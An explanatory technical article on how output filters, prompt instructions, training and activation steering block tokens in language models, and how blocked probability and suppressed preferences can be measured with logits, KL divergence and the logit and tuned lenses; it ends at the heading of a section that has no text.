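# Whether language models still represent the tokens they are blocked from producing, and how to measure it

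## Blocked tokens and the places where blocking happens

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At every step, the network gives each token a probability of coming next, and a program picks one. People who run models often want to keep particular words out of the text, such as a slur, a worn-out phrase, or the name of a function that does not exist in the library they are using. A blocked token is one that the model is prevented or discouraged from producing by a filter on the output, a sentence in the prompt, further training, or a direct change to the numbers inside the network. Any of these can keep the token out of the text, but the text alone does not show whether the network still represents it as likely to come next.

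*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) uses 2,500 prompts that each have one natural completion, so the unblocked model has an obvious top prediction. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is" has "Paris" as its blocked word. Banning a single token would leave other variants of the word open, because a vocabulary usually holds separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and for its different capitalisations. Rana counts a word in its given, lower-case, capitalised and upper-case forms, each with and without the space, but does not count related words such as "Parisian". That makes at most eight variants, and six for "Paris", because its given form is already capitalised.

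### How a model produces one token

The network first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. These figures come from *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist's post introducing the logit lens, a way of reading token preferences from the middle of the network. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in this model).

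*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running vector at each position the residual stream, a term still in use. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. At any depth, the residual stream at a position is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

A layer has two parts. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. The other part, attention, is the only operation that carries information from one token to another, as Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*, explain. At each position, attention computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the query of the current position with the keys of all positions up to and including that one, turns the comparison scores into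 weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

(A final matrix, omitted here, maps this average back into the residual stream.) Positions after the current one get a score of minus infinity, which becomes a weight of zero. The output at a position therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), this property makes token-by-token generation possible.

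The prediction of the next word comes from the last position, here the one that holds "is". After the final layer the network normalises the vector at that position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{w} e^{\ell(w)}}$$

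Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the first two number columns give the tokens' logits and probabilities, and the other two are for filters discussed below.

| Token | Logit | Probability | " Paris" set to −∞ | " Paris" lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 5 | 0.831 | 0 | 0.197 |
| " located" | 3 | 0.112 | 0.665 | 0.534 |
| " a" | 2 | 0.041 | 0.245 | 0.197 |
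| " Lyon" | 1 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.072 |

A program outside the network then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

On that next run, the network processes only the new token. The program stores the keys and values of the earlier positions in a cache and reuses them, since later tokens cannot change them. The computation at "is" can influence what the model writes later only through these cached keys and values and the written tokens themselves.

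Each layer computes its keys and values from its input vector, so the last layer's output at "is" never enters the cache. That output goes only to the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, and the cache doesn't hold those either. Later positions can read the cached keys and values, which may or may not carry some of the preference for "Paris", but they can't read the final preference itself.

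### Blocking after the network has run

An output filter is a rule that the program applies to the logits after the network computes them and before the program draws a token. The simplest version is a ban list. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines the operation as adding a mask to the logits, with 0 for every allowed token and minus infinity for every blocked one. Softmax then gives the blocked tokens a probability of exactly zero and scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens in proportion, as in the fourth column of the table. The blocked mass is the total probability that the unfiltered model gives to the blocked tokens at that step. Here it is 0.831, the probability of " Paris" before filtering.

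Masks block vocabulary entries, which do not match words one to one. *GRID* (2026), which describes a filter for database queries, notes that two entries can share one spelling. A filter that removes only the token " Paris" also leaves the model free to spell the word with smaller tokens. A ban can also block too much when a word always needs several tokens. If "catatonic" splits into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token blocks every other word that begins with it, as *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) points out. The *logits process* module in vLLM, a program for serving language models, instead blocks the last token, and only when the earlier tokens are already in the text. This spares the other words, but the model writes "cat" before the ban takes effect, so anyone measuring the blocked preference has to decide which of the two steps to examine.

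Logit bias is a milder alternative to the ban list. The program adds a fixed number to a token's logit at every step, whatever the context, without changing the model's weights. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, write this as $\operatorname{softmax}(\ell + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the list of added numbers. Softmax never gives zero for a finite logit, so a finite bias never fully excludes a token. A bias of −3 leaves " Paris" at about 20% in the example. The bias of −100 that Paech and colleagues used for their bans lowers this to roughly $2 \times 10^{-43}$, which is equivalent to a true ban in practice.

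Grammar masks reach the same operation from the other side, by specifying what the text may be. The user supplies a formal grammar, for instance the rules of a programming language, and the filter works out at each step which tokens are still possible. Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, give the definition. Write $x$ for the text so far, $b(v)$ for the characters of token $v$, and $L(G)$ for the set of strings that the grammar accepts. The mask admits $v$ exactly when some continuation $y$ exists such that

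$$x\, b(v)\, y \in L(G)$$

and it admits a stop token only when $x$ is already a complete string of the grammar. Imagine a grammar that accepts "Lyon", "Marseille" and "Pau" as answers. It rules out the token "Paris" although nobody put "Paris" on a list, while the token "Pa" survives, since "u" could follow.

Some filters act only after a forbidden word or phrase has appeared. The sampler of Paech and colleagues scans the text after each token. When it finds a forbidden word or phrase, it returns to the position where the forbidden text began and multiplies the probability of that text's first token by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. It then draws again from the candidates that remain reasonably probable. At $s = 0.1$ the factor is one tenth, which would take " Paris" from 0.83 to about 0.33 after rescaling. If the sampler draws the same token again, it keeps it. Because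 generation restarts from the earlier position, later tokens cannot attend to the keys and values of the discarded text.

None of these rules puts anything into the network. The prompt doesn't mention a ban, the weights don't change, and the activations at "is" are the same whether the filter is on or off. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) says that grammar-constrained methods restrict and rescale the model's distribution without modifying it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* that their guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

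The only trace of the filter is the substitute token, the one that the program writes in place of the blocked one. If that is " Lyon", the network next processes "The capital of France is Lyon". The sentence is false and the model would seldom have produced it unaided, but nothing in it separates a ban from an unlucky draw, or from a mistake that a user typed. (If the prompt also describes the required format, as it well may when a grammar is in use, the case is no longer this clean.)

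### Blocking inside the prompt, the weights or the activations

Instructed suppression blocks a word through the prompt. Rana's unblocked condition asks for exactly one English word in answer to the question, and the blocked condition adds the sentence 'Do not use the word "[X]" anywhere in your answer', where X is the forbidden word. The weights don't change and no filter removes "Paris", so the model can still produce it with whatever probability the instruction leaves it. However, the instruction also puts "Paris" in the prompt, and attention can read that word's keys and values at every layer when the model answers. This makes instructed suppression awkward to study, because an instrument that finds "Paris" in the activations may be detecting the effect of either the question or the instruction.

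Trained suppression changes the weights. Paech and colleagues again supply a clear case, a method that they call Final Token Preference Optimization. Each training example is an unfinished text together with the token that would have begun a banned phrase and several acceptable alternatives. Their illustration is a story that breaks off after "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" as the rejected token and "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as the chosen ones. For each chosen token $c$ and the rejected token $r$, training looks at the gap between their logits,

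$$\Delta_c = \ell(c) - \ell(r)$$

and pushes until the gap reaches a set margin. In the four-token example the gap between " Lyon" and " Paris" is −4, and with a margin of 2 training would have to move the two logits six points closer to the desired order. Further terms in the objective hold the rest of the vocabulary near its old values.

After such training, the prompt doesn't need to mention the ban, which exists only as a difference between the old and new weights. Which layers change depends on the method. In their main experiments, Paech and colleagues trained only the last five layers and the unembedding matrix of gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, and froze the layers below. On the same text, the frozen layers should produce the same activations as before. The training objective also involves only the logits. Without freezing, when training updates every layer, there is less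 reason to expect the lower layers' activations to stay the same.

The remaining kind of blocking acts on the activations while the model runs. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, where a player describes a word without using the related words listed on a card. They compared several kinds of blocking on the same cards. One condition named the forbidden words in the prompt. Another set the logits of matching tokens to minus infinity. A token matched if it was a prefix of a forbidden stem or started with one, so "Pa" would be banned along with "Paris". A third condition backtracked after the model produced a complete forbidden word.

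For the steering condition they used gemma-3-4b-it and a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a model's activations into many components of which only a few are active at a time. They ran the model on the Italian for "The forbidden word is …", once per forbidden word, and picked the component that responded most strongly to the word at layer 29, about 85% of the way through the network. During generation they averaged the directions of these components into a vector $d$ and changed the residual stream $h$ at that layer to

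$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, d$$

with $\alpha$ set so as to push away from the forbidden concepts.

The prompt in this condition did not mention the forbidden words. For a given text, everything up to layer 29 is the same as it would be without steering. The layers above it receive an altered vector and compute their keys and values from it, so the alteration enters the cache. Measurements from those upper layers therefore combine the effect of steering with any preference the model already had.

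### Three questions in place of one

The question of whether a model "still represents" a blocked word combines several questions, at least three of which need separate answers.

When an output filter blocks a token, the logits from before the filter, at the step where it acted, are enough to show whether the token had probability. Other kinds of blocking require a comparison. For an instruction that forbids a word, Rana computes the word's probability with and without the instruction. For trained suppression, the comparison is between the weights before and after training, and for steering, it is between runs with and without steering.

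*Can the blocked token be read from the activations?* At the last layer of the position "is", this question adds nothing to the one about probability, because the logits are a fixed function of that layer's activation vector. It is a separate question at earlier layers, and at later positions once a substitute token is in the text. Tools for studying it include the logit lens and probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a concept from activations.

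A probe can succeed on information that no later computation uses, so its success doesn't show that the information affects the text. For example, the final vector at "is" may yield 0.83 for " Paris", but the model's design prevents any later position from reading that vector. Establishing an effect requires an intervention such as activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another and checks whether the output changes.

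A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, and the pattern of answers can depend on the kind of blocking. A filter can remove a token that held nearly all the probability, and the model can then write sentences that the token does not influence. An instruction not to use a word makes that word readable in the model's activations almost by definition, because the word is in the prompt, whether or not the model was likely to write it. Training could bring a token's probability close to zero but leave the preference for it readable a few layers before the output, or it could remove the preference from those layers too.

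## The probability that an output filter removes

The amount that an output filter removes at one step is the blocked mass. With $P(v)$ for the unfiltered probability of token $v$ and $B$ for the set of blocked tokens, it is the sum

$$m = \sum_{v \in B} P(v)$$

The allowed tokens hold the remaining $1-m$, so the rescaling after a mask divides each of their probabilities by that amount:

$$Q(v) = \frac{P(v)}{1-m} \quad \text{for } v \notin B$$

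Suppose that a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and that the model gives the first token of its answer the invented probabilities below. ("The" and "It" would begin full sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris".)

| First token | Unfiltered | "Paris" blocked |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0 |
| "The" | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| "Lyon" | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| "It" | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| all others | 0.03 | 0.15 |

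The blocked mass is 0.80, so every allowed probability grows by a factor of 1/0.20 = 5. The ratios between the allowed tokens don't change, so "The" is 1.6 times as probable as "Lyon" in both columns.

The usual measure of how far the filtered distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(Q/P)$ over draws from $Q$. Here the ratio $Q/P$ is the same for every allowed token, so the average is simply the logarithm of that ratio:

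$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{v \notin B} Q(v) \log \frac{Q(v)}{P(v)} = -\log(1-m)$$

In the example, this is $-\log_2 0.20 = 2.32$ bits. A blocked mass of 0.5 gives 1 bit, and a blocked mass of 0.99 gives 6.64 bits.

The filtered column alone gives no information about $m$. A model that gave "Paris" only 0.01 and split the other 0.99 among the remaining tokens in the same proportions would have the same filtered column. Measuring the blocked mass therefore requires information from before the filter.

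### Does minus infinity distort the distribution?

Lee (2025), in *(G)I-DLE*, argues that setting logits to minus infinity distorts the distribution over the allowed tokens, and proposes a replacement that minimises KL divergence. Lee applied it to Korean text generation with Qwen2.5, a family of multilingual models, blocking Chinese, Japanese and Russian characters.

The identity above is enough to test the claim. Lee's target is the model's distribution given that the next token is an allowed one, which is $Q$. Lee's formula for ordinary masking divides each allowed probability by the total of the allowed ones, which is also $Q$. Nor can any other distribution do better. For every distribution $R$ that gives the blocked tokens zero,

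$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, P) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(R \,\|\, Q) - \log(1-m)$$

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when $R = Q$, so plain masking already reaches the minimum. Lee's implementation subtracts the constant $\log(1-m)$ from the log-probability of every allowed token. This has no effect, because adding the same constant to all of softmax's inputs doesn't change its output.

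Lee nonetheless reports different scores for the two methods. GPT-4o graded the answers to 90 questions from 1 to 5. The 14-billion-parameter model averaged 4.93 with plain masking and 4.97 with the new method, a difference of three points over all 90 answers together. The 7-billion model averaged 4.90 with both. The largest gap, 0.07 on the smallest model, is about a third of the standard error that Lee's own variances imply if one treats the two runs as independent, and none of the gaps reaches one standard error. Lee also credits the method with steadier quality, but on the two smaller models its scores varied slightly more than those of plain masking. Two sets of random draws from a single distribution would give differences of this size. (A later step that treated positive and negative scores differently could in principle separate the methods, but Lee describes none.)

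Lee is right that masking widens the absolute gaps between token probabilities. "The" leads "Lyon" by 0.03 before the filter and by 0.15 after it. But the same widening occurs in the target distribution, so it isn't a departure from the target. Masking does cause a distortion, but only over several steps, and renormalising at each step doesn't remove it.

### The same step: yes, by construction

Does the model still give "Paris" its 0.80 while the filter is blocking it? The answer follows from three premises about how generation works.

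1. The weights and the text so far determine the logits. *Attention Meets Reachability* writes this as $\ell_t = W h_t + b$, where $h_t$ is the final vector at the last position, $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $b$ is a fixed list of offsets.
2. The filter doesn't change the weights or the text that the network has just read.
3. The filter takes $\ell_t$ as its input, so it can start only after the network has finished the step.

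If "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 without the ban, it still has 0.80 with the ban before the filter is applied, apart from rounding. No experiment is needed to show this, and a measured difference would point to a fault in the set-up.

The argument is compatible with a small blocked mass. A ban on "xylophone", for example, would remove almost nothing here. But the blocked mass can be large in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked a frontier model for code in TileLang, a language for tensor computations that has a type called `T.Tensor`. Without constraints, the model wrote `T.Buffer`, the name used in a related language, in every sample, so a filter that forbids `T.Buffer` in that position would block what the model nearly always writes.

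The premises describe ordinary output filters, and *Attention Meets Reachability* discusses two designs that fit them less well. In the first, an engine saves time by computing logits only for the allowed tokens. It never computes the logit for "Paris", but $h_t$ is unchanged, so a researcher could still recover that logit by multiplying $h_t$ by the full unembedding matrix. The second design feeds the state of the grammar into a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of its many feed-forward blocks. The grammar would then influence the routing and therefore the activations, so the argument would fail.

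The blocked mass also has to be computed again at every step. Once the program has written "The" instead of "Paris", the network reads a different text and produces new logits, and the three premises don't relate the new blocked mass to the old one. It might be 0.98 after "The capital of France is" and close to zero after "Lyon". The 0.80 itself never enters the cache, and experiments would have to determine whether the cached keys and values carry part of the preference forward.

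### From tokens to words

The blocked mass measures the probability of tokens, but people usually want to ban a word. The 0.80 probability for the token "Paris" includes cases where the model would have gone on to write "Parisian" and leaves out the word's other variants.

Rana deals with this by computing the probability that the first word of the answer is the forbidden word $X$. Write $V(X)$ for the capital and space variants of $X$, $t(v)$ for the tokens into which the tokeniser splits variant $v$, and $c$ for the prompt, which contains no ban. Then

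$$P_0 = \sum_{v \in V(X)} P(t(v) \mid c)\; P(\text{end} \mid c, t(v))$$

If a variant needs several tokens, the first factor is the product of their probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The second factor, which excludes "Parisian", is the probability that the word ends there, meaning that the next token doesn't begin with a letter or a digit. Each variant is a different complete first word, so no two can occur together and their probabilities can be added.

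With more invented numbers, consistent with the 0.80 above, the calculation looks like this. The two variants that it leaves out have negligible probability.

| Variant | Tokens | $P(t(v) \mid c)$ | $P(\text{end})$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | one | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.7840 |
| " Paris" | one | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0098 |
| "paris" | "par", "is" | 0.004 × 0.50 = 0.0020 | 0.95 | 0.0019 |
| "PARIS" | "PAR", "IS" | 0.003 × 0.90 = 0.0027 | 1.00 | 0.0027 |
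| Sum | | | | 0.7984 |

The result is close to 0.80 partly by luck, because the word endings subtract 0.016 and the other variants add 0.014. The ending factor could matter much more for a short word that begins many longer ones.

$P_0$ also takes more computation than the blocked mass, because it requires more than one set of logits. To get the probability of an ending, the researcher has to append "Paris" to the prompt and run the network again. This works even when the word is banned, because the network can process any text it receives.

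$P_0$ counts only the tokeniser's own split of a word, so it omits spellings in smaller tokens, such as "Par" followed by "is". These are normally rare, but a ban makes them more common. Suppose "Par" has a probability of 0.002 and "is" follows it 90% of the time. Without a filter, this route produces "Paris" in 0.18% of answers. If the filter blocks only the single token "Paris", it multiplies the probability of "Par" by five, and this route produces "Paris" in 0.9% of answers. At a blocked mass of 0.999, the factor would be 1,000. To block the word reliably, a filter therefore has to check the characters of the text as well as the token IDs.

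A word can also appear later in the answer. The 0.08 probability of "The" does not count toward $P_0$, although most answers that begin this way would presumably later name Paris. Rana reduces this problem by using one-word answers. Rana tried to select prompts with values of $P_0$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, but few had intermediate values.

### How unlikely the substitute was

Blocked mass describes what the filter took away. It doesn't show how far down the model's ranking the program had to go for a replacement. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, a stress test that keeps blocking a model's preferred next words, measure this with what they call injected surprisal. The surprisal of a token is $-\log_2$ of its probability, so rarer tokens have more of it. Injected surprisal is the surprisal of the token that the program wrote, $x^*$, minus that of the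 model's top choice, $x^{\text{top}}$:

$$\Delta S = \log_2 \frac{P(x^{\text{top}})}{P(x^*)}$$

If the program always takes the most probable allowed token, it replaces "Paris" with "The", and the injected surprisal is $\log_2(0.80/0.08) = 3.32$ bits. Both probabilities come from the unfiltered distribution. Using the filtered probability of "The", 0.40, would give only 1 bit, because filtering lowers the surprisal of every allowed token by the 2.32 bits calculated earlier.

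Filters that block similar probability mass can inject very different amounts of surprisal. When a filter blocks a top token with a probability of 0.50 and the runner-up has 0.49, it injects 0.03 bits. If the other 0.50 is instead spread evenly over 500 tokens, it injects almost 9 bits. The blocked mass is 0.50 and the KL divergence is 1 bit in both cases. If a filter blocks only the 0.49 runner-up, a program that always picks the most probable token produces the same output as it would without the filter, so the injected surprisal is zero even though the blocked mass is 0.49.

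For a whole text, Kamijo and colleagues add up the values and divide by the number of interventions. They block tokens only where the model's top choice begins a new word, because blocking tokens mid-word mostly damages spelling. In one check on school mathematics problems, gemma-3-12b-it got 1% right with mid-word blocking and 81% with a stronger intervention at word starts. They identify word starts by the marker that tokenisers put on tokens with a leading space. This can miss the first token of an answer, which often lacks the marker, so it might well leave "Paris" unblocked in the example.

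### Masking each step and conditioning the whole text

"The model's distribution without Paris" can mean two things. A mask removes the forbidden token at every step. Conditioning takes all the complete texts that the unfiltered model could write, discards those that contain "Paris", and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The two methods give the same distribution for a single token, as the test of Lee's claim showed, but generally give different ones over two steps.

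In an extended version of the example, "Paris" can come up at one later point in the answer. Let $h$ be the probability that the unfiltered model, after a given first token, finishes without writing "Paris". The unfiltered model nearly always writes "Paris" after starting with "The" or "It", so $h$ is low for both tokens.

| First token | Unfiltered | $h$ | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
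| "Paris" | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The" | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.026 |
| "Lyon" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.721 |
| "It" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| all others | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.240 |

The last column is each unfiltered probability times its $h$, divided by the sum of these products, 0.0624. With masking, 40% of answers start with "The" and continue to "The capital of France is", where the next token must come from the 2% of probability that isn't on "Paris". Conditioning mostly avoids starting with "The", because few acceptable texts begin that way.

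*Attention Meets Reachability* gives the general rule. With $x$ for the text so far and $h(x)$ for the probability of an acceptable finish from there, the conditioned probability of the next token is

$$P(v \mid x)\,\frac{h(xv)}{h(x)}$$

Masking matches this exactly when $h(xv)$ is the same for every allowed token $v$. The more the values of $h$ differ, the further apart the two distributions can be.

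The identity for blocked mass also holds for whole texts. The unfiltered model breaks the rule in 93.76% of its answers, so the distribution conditioned on obeying the rule is $-\log_2 0.0624 = 4.00$ bits from the original, the minimum for any method that obeys the rule. Masking gives a distribution 5.90 bits from the original, with 2.32 bits coming from the first step and an average of 3.57 from the second. Masking therefore adds 1.90 bits of distortion that the rule doesn't require.

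Masking can distort the probabilities far more than this. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability. If a rule forbids AA, the other three strings should each have a probability of one third, which is what conditioning gives. Masking gives AB a half, because every text that begins with A must then continue with B. If the model would follow A with B only once in 10,000 times, masking still gives AB a half, about 5,000 times its probability under conditioning.

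Melcer and colleagues also had Mistral-7B-Instruct summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A. When masking enforced this rule, the model produced "computionl" and "the brn", along with Cyrillic characters that look like Latin ones. It had evidently begun words that need an A, and the mask forced it to skip letters.

Exact conditioning is possible but slow. The simplest method is to generate complete answers without a filter and discard those that break the rule, which takes 16 attempts on average in the Paris example. The number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the answer if every token could break the rule. Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise that backs up part of the way after each error. In a simulation with three equally likely letters and strings of length three, they forbade eight of the nine strings that begin with A. The KL divergence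 from the ideal distribution was 0.38 for masking, 0.15 for their method, and 0.001 for a slower method that remembers every rejected string and starts again.

*The Parser Already Knows* instead trains a small model to estimate $h$ from the state of the parser that computes the grammar mask. Like the exact correction, this one only multiplies the output probabilities, so even perfect conditioning would not change the activations at the current step.

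A high average of blocked mass over masked text partly reflects situations that the mask itself created. In the example, masking leads 60% of answers into "The" or "It", where the mass on "Paris" reaches 0.98, while conditioning would lead about 4% there. It is safer to report the blocked mass at the first intervention separately from the mass at later ones, and to say which text preceded each measurement.

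### Raw and processed log-probabilities

The probability that a filter removes is the sum of the blocked tokens' probabilities, computed by applying softmax to the logits before any filter, penalty or temperature setting changes them. Custom code needs to save a copy of these logits, because many processing functions overwrite them in place.

In Transformers, a widely used library for running open models, the names are easy to mix up. According to Hugging Face's *generation utils*, the output called `scores` holds the processed values and the one called `logits` holds the unprocessed values. The forum thread *Obtain raw logits before decoding scaling is applied* gives a call that records both in the same run. Having both allows a check that doesn't involve the blocked token at all. If the filter is the only processing step, then for any allowed token

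$$m = 1 - \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

For "The" this gives 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 0.80.

vLLM returns log-probabilities from before filtering by default. Its sampler documentation, as of June 2026, places that calculation ahead of allow-lists, banned words, logit bias, repetition penalties and temperature, and offers other settings that return processed values. A comment in the code notes that the previous version of the sampler used processed values, so the same request can mean different things in different releases. The documented steps don't mention grammar masks. For those, the label "raw" alone doesn't settle the matter.

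The same-step argument supplies a test for such cases, which is to request the first token of an answer with the filter on and again with it off, then compare the log-probabilities. If the engine reports raw values, they must match, with "Paris" at −0.22 and "The" at −2.53 (in natural logarithms) both times. If it reports processed values, turning the filter on lowers "Paris" to minus infinity or removes it from the list, and raises "The" to −0.92.

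A blocked token can also be missing because the list of returned log probabilities is too short. According to an answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, vLLM's default limit is 20 tokens per step, and users can raise it to the size of the vocabulary, but this is considerably slower. The sampler can also return values for specific token IDs, which suits a fixed ban list. If a list of raw values is truncated, the total probability of the blocked tokens is at least the sum of the probabilities of those on the list, and at most that sum plus the probability missing from the list.

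Closed models give less access to log-probabilities, and that access changes. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. They could get the log-probability of the token the model had written, but on several models a request for two or more alternatives caused a server error. One user noted that a failing request later succeeded on GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, log-probabilities seem to be unavailable. A poster in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates this to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that the list of log-probabilities came back empty whenever a JSON schema constrained the output, which is when a researcher would want it to see what the constraint had removed. These are users' observations, and anyone planning a study should repeat the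 tests on the model they intend to use.

One can still measure a blocked token's unfiltered probability when the interface doesn't list alternative tokens, because the probability is the same in a separate run without the filter. If the interface returns only the log-probability of the written token, one can sample without a ban until "Paris" appears and read its value. If it returns no log-probabilities, one can count how often "Paris" appears. With 400 unfiltered answers and a true probability of 0.80, the standard error is 0.02. Counting works poorly for rare tokens, since a token with a probability of 0.001 would probably not appear in 400 answers. It also measures the distribution after temperature and any truncation of unlikely tokens, and for a reasoning model it averages over the hidden reasoning that came first.

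For steps after the first, the separate run must start from exactly the text that the filtered run had produced. This requires an interface that lets the user supply the beginning of the model's answer. Without one, only the first token can be measured this way. Even with such an interface, closed models do not expose their activations, so studying the layers below the output requires a model with open weights.

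## Reading token preferences from intermediate layers

With open weights, a researcher can record the residual stream after every layer and look for the blocked token before it reaches the output. The simplest tool for this, the logit lens, needs no new parts. It takes the vector from an intermediate layer and converts it into token scores as if the remaining layers added nothing. For the vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, the steps are:

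1. Apply the model's final normalisation to $h_\ell$, once.
2. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$.
3. Apply softmax.
4. Record the blocked token's logit, its probability and its rank in the whole vocabulary.

The first three steps amount to

$$\operatorname{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The value for "Paris" is its lens probability. It is hypothetical, since no program draws tokens from an intermediate layer.

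At the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's real output. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, the lens must give 0.80 too. Any other value points to an error, such as a missing or doubled normalisation. It is easy to normalise twice because some software returns the last layer's vector already normalised. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of letter counting, normalises a vector only if it has not just come out of a normalisation layer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula without the normalisation, and code that copies it exactly would fail the check on most current models.

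### A token that rises and falls

A toy model has three tokens, two-dimensional vectors and no normalisation. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "river" and (1, 1) for "the". A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the state, so in the state (1.4, 0.6) the logit of "Paris" is 2 × 1.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 2.8.

| Layer | State | Logits: "Paris", "river", "the" | Lens probability of "Paris" | Rank |
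|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.4, 2.0, 1.2 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 2 | (1.4, 0.6) | 2.8, 1.2, 2.0 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 (output) | (0.4, 1.4) | 0.8, 2.8, 1.8 | 0.09 | 3 |

The output gives "Paris" a probability of 9% and doesn't show that the token was well ahead one layer earlier. The logit alone isn't enough either. In the table, the logit of "Paris" doubles from layer 1 to layer 3, but its probability falls because the logit of "river" rises more.

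The lens probability also depends on the vector's length. Halving the second state to (0.7, 0.3) lowers the lens probability to 0.47, although the direction is the same and "Paris" still ranks first. Normalisation removes this effect, which makes lens probabilities easier to compare across layers whose vectors differ in length.

Real models produce the same rise and fall even when no token is blocked. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist ran the lens on GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor", and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer predicted "co",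 presumably the start of "copilot".

### Why early layers give misleading readings

The logit lens works only if an intermediate layer already stores "Paris" along the direction that the unembedding matrix maps to that token. Nostalgebraist gives two reasons why this might hold. Each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Neither reason guarantees it, because a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, which would keep all the information but stop the lens from working.

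Suppose the layers after the toy model's first state rotate every vector clockwise by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (y, −x). The state (0.2, 1) then becomes (1, −0.2), and the output gives "Paris" 0.72. The logit lens on the first state still gives "Paris" 0.12 and ranks it last.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B and unreliable ones on BLOOM. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens also fails on OPT and that its readings are biased towards certain tokens. This bias is a particular danger in a study of one blocked word, because that word could be one of the favoured tokens.

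The lens can also miss information well past the early layers. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens ranked the token poorly until the last layers. To copy the word, the model must have kept some trace of the first "plasma" in a form or at a position that the lens did not show. A low lens probability is therefore weak evidence that a preference is absent.

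### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a learned translation between the intermediate layer and the output. Each layer gets its own affine map, which is a matrix $A_\ell$ plus a constant vector $b_\ell$. With normalisation left out, the logits are

$$W_U\,(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training runs ordinary text through the frozen model and adjusts the map to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's distribution and the model's real output. The resulting predictions had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens's, meaning they gave more probability to the tokens that actually followed, and they were closer to the final layer's distribution.

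This objective can hide what the later layers removed. Suppose the toy model's last layer always adds (−1, 0.8), which turns its second state into its third. A tuned lens can learn this shift and would then give "Paris" 0.09 at layer 2, where the logit lens gives it 0.61. The 0.09 correctly predicts the output but hides that "Paris" was ahead at layer 2. This only affects changes regular enough to learn from the training text, and a change that occurs only when the prompt bans a word would rarely appear there.

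### The Jacobian lens

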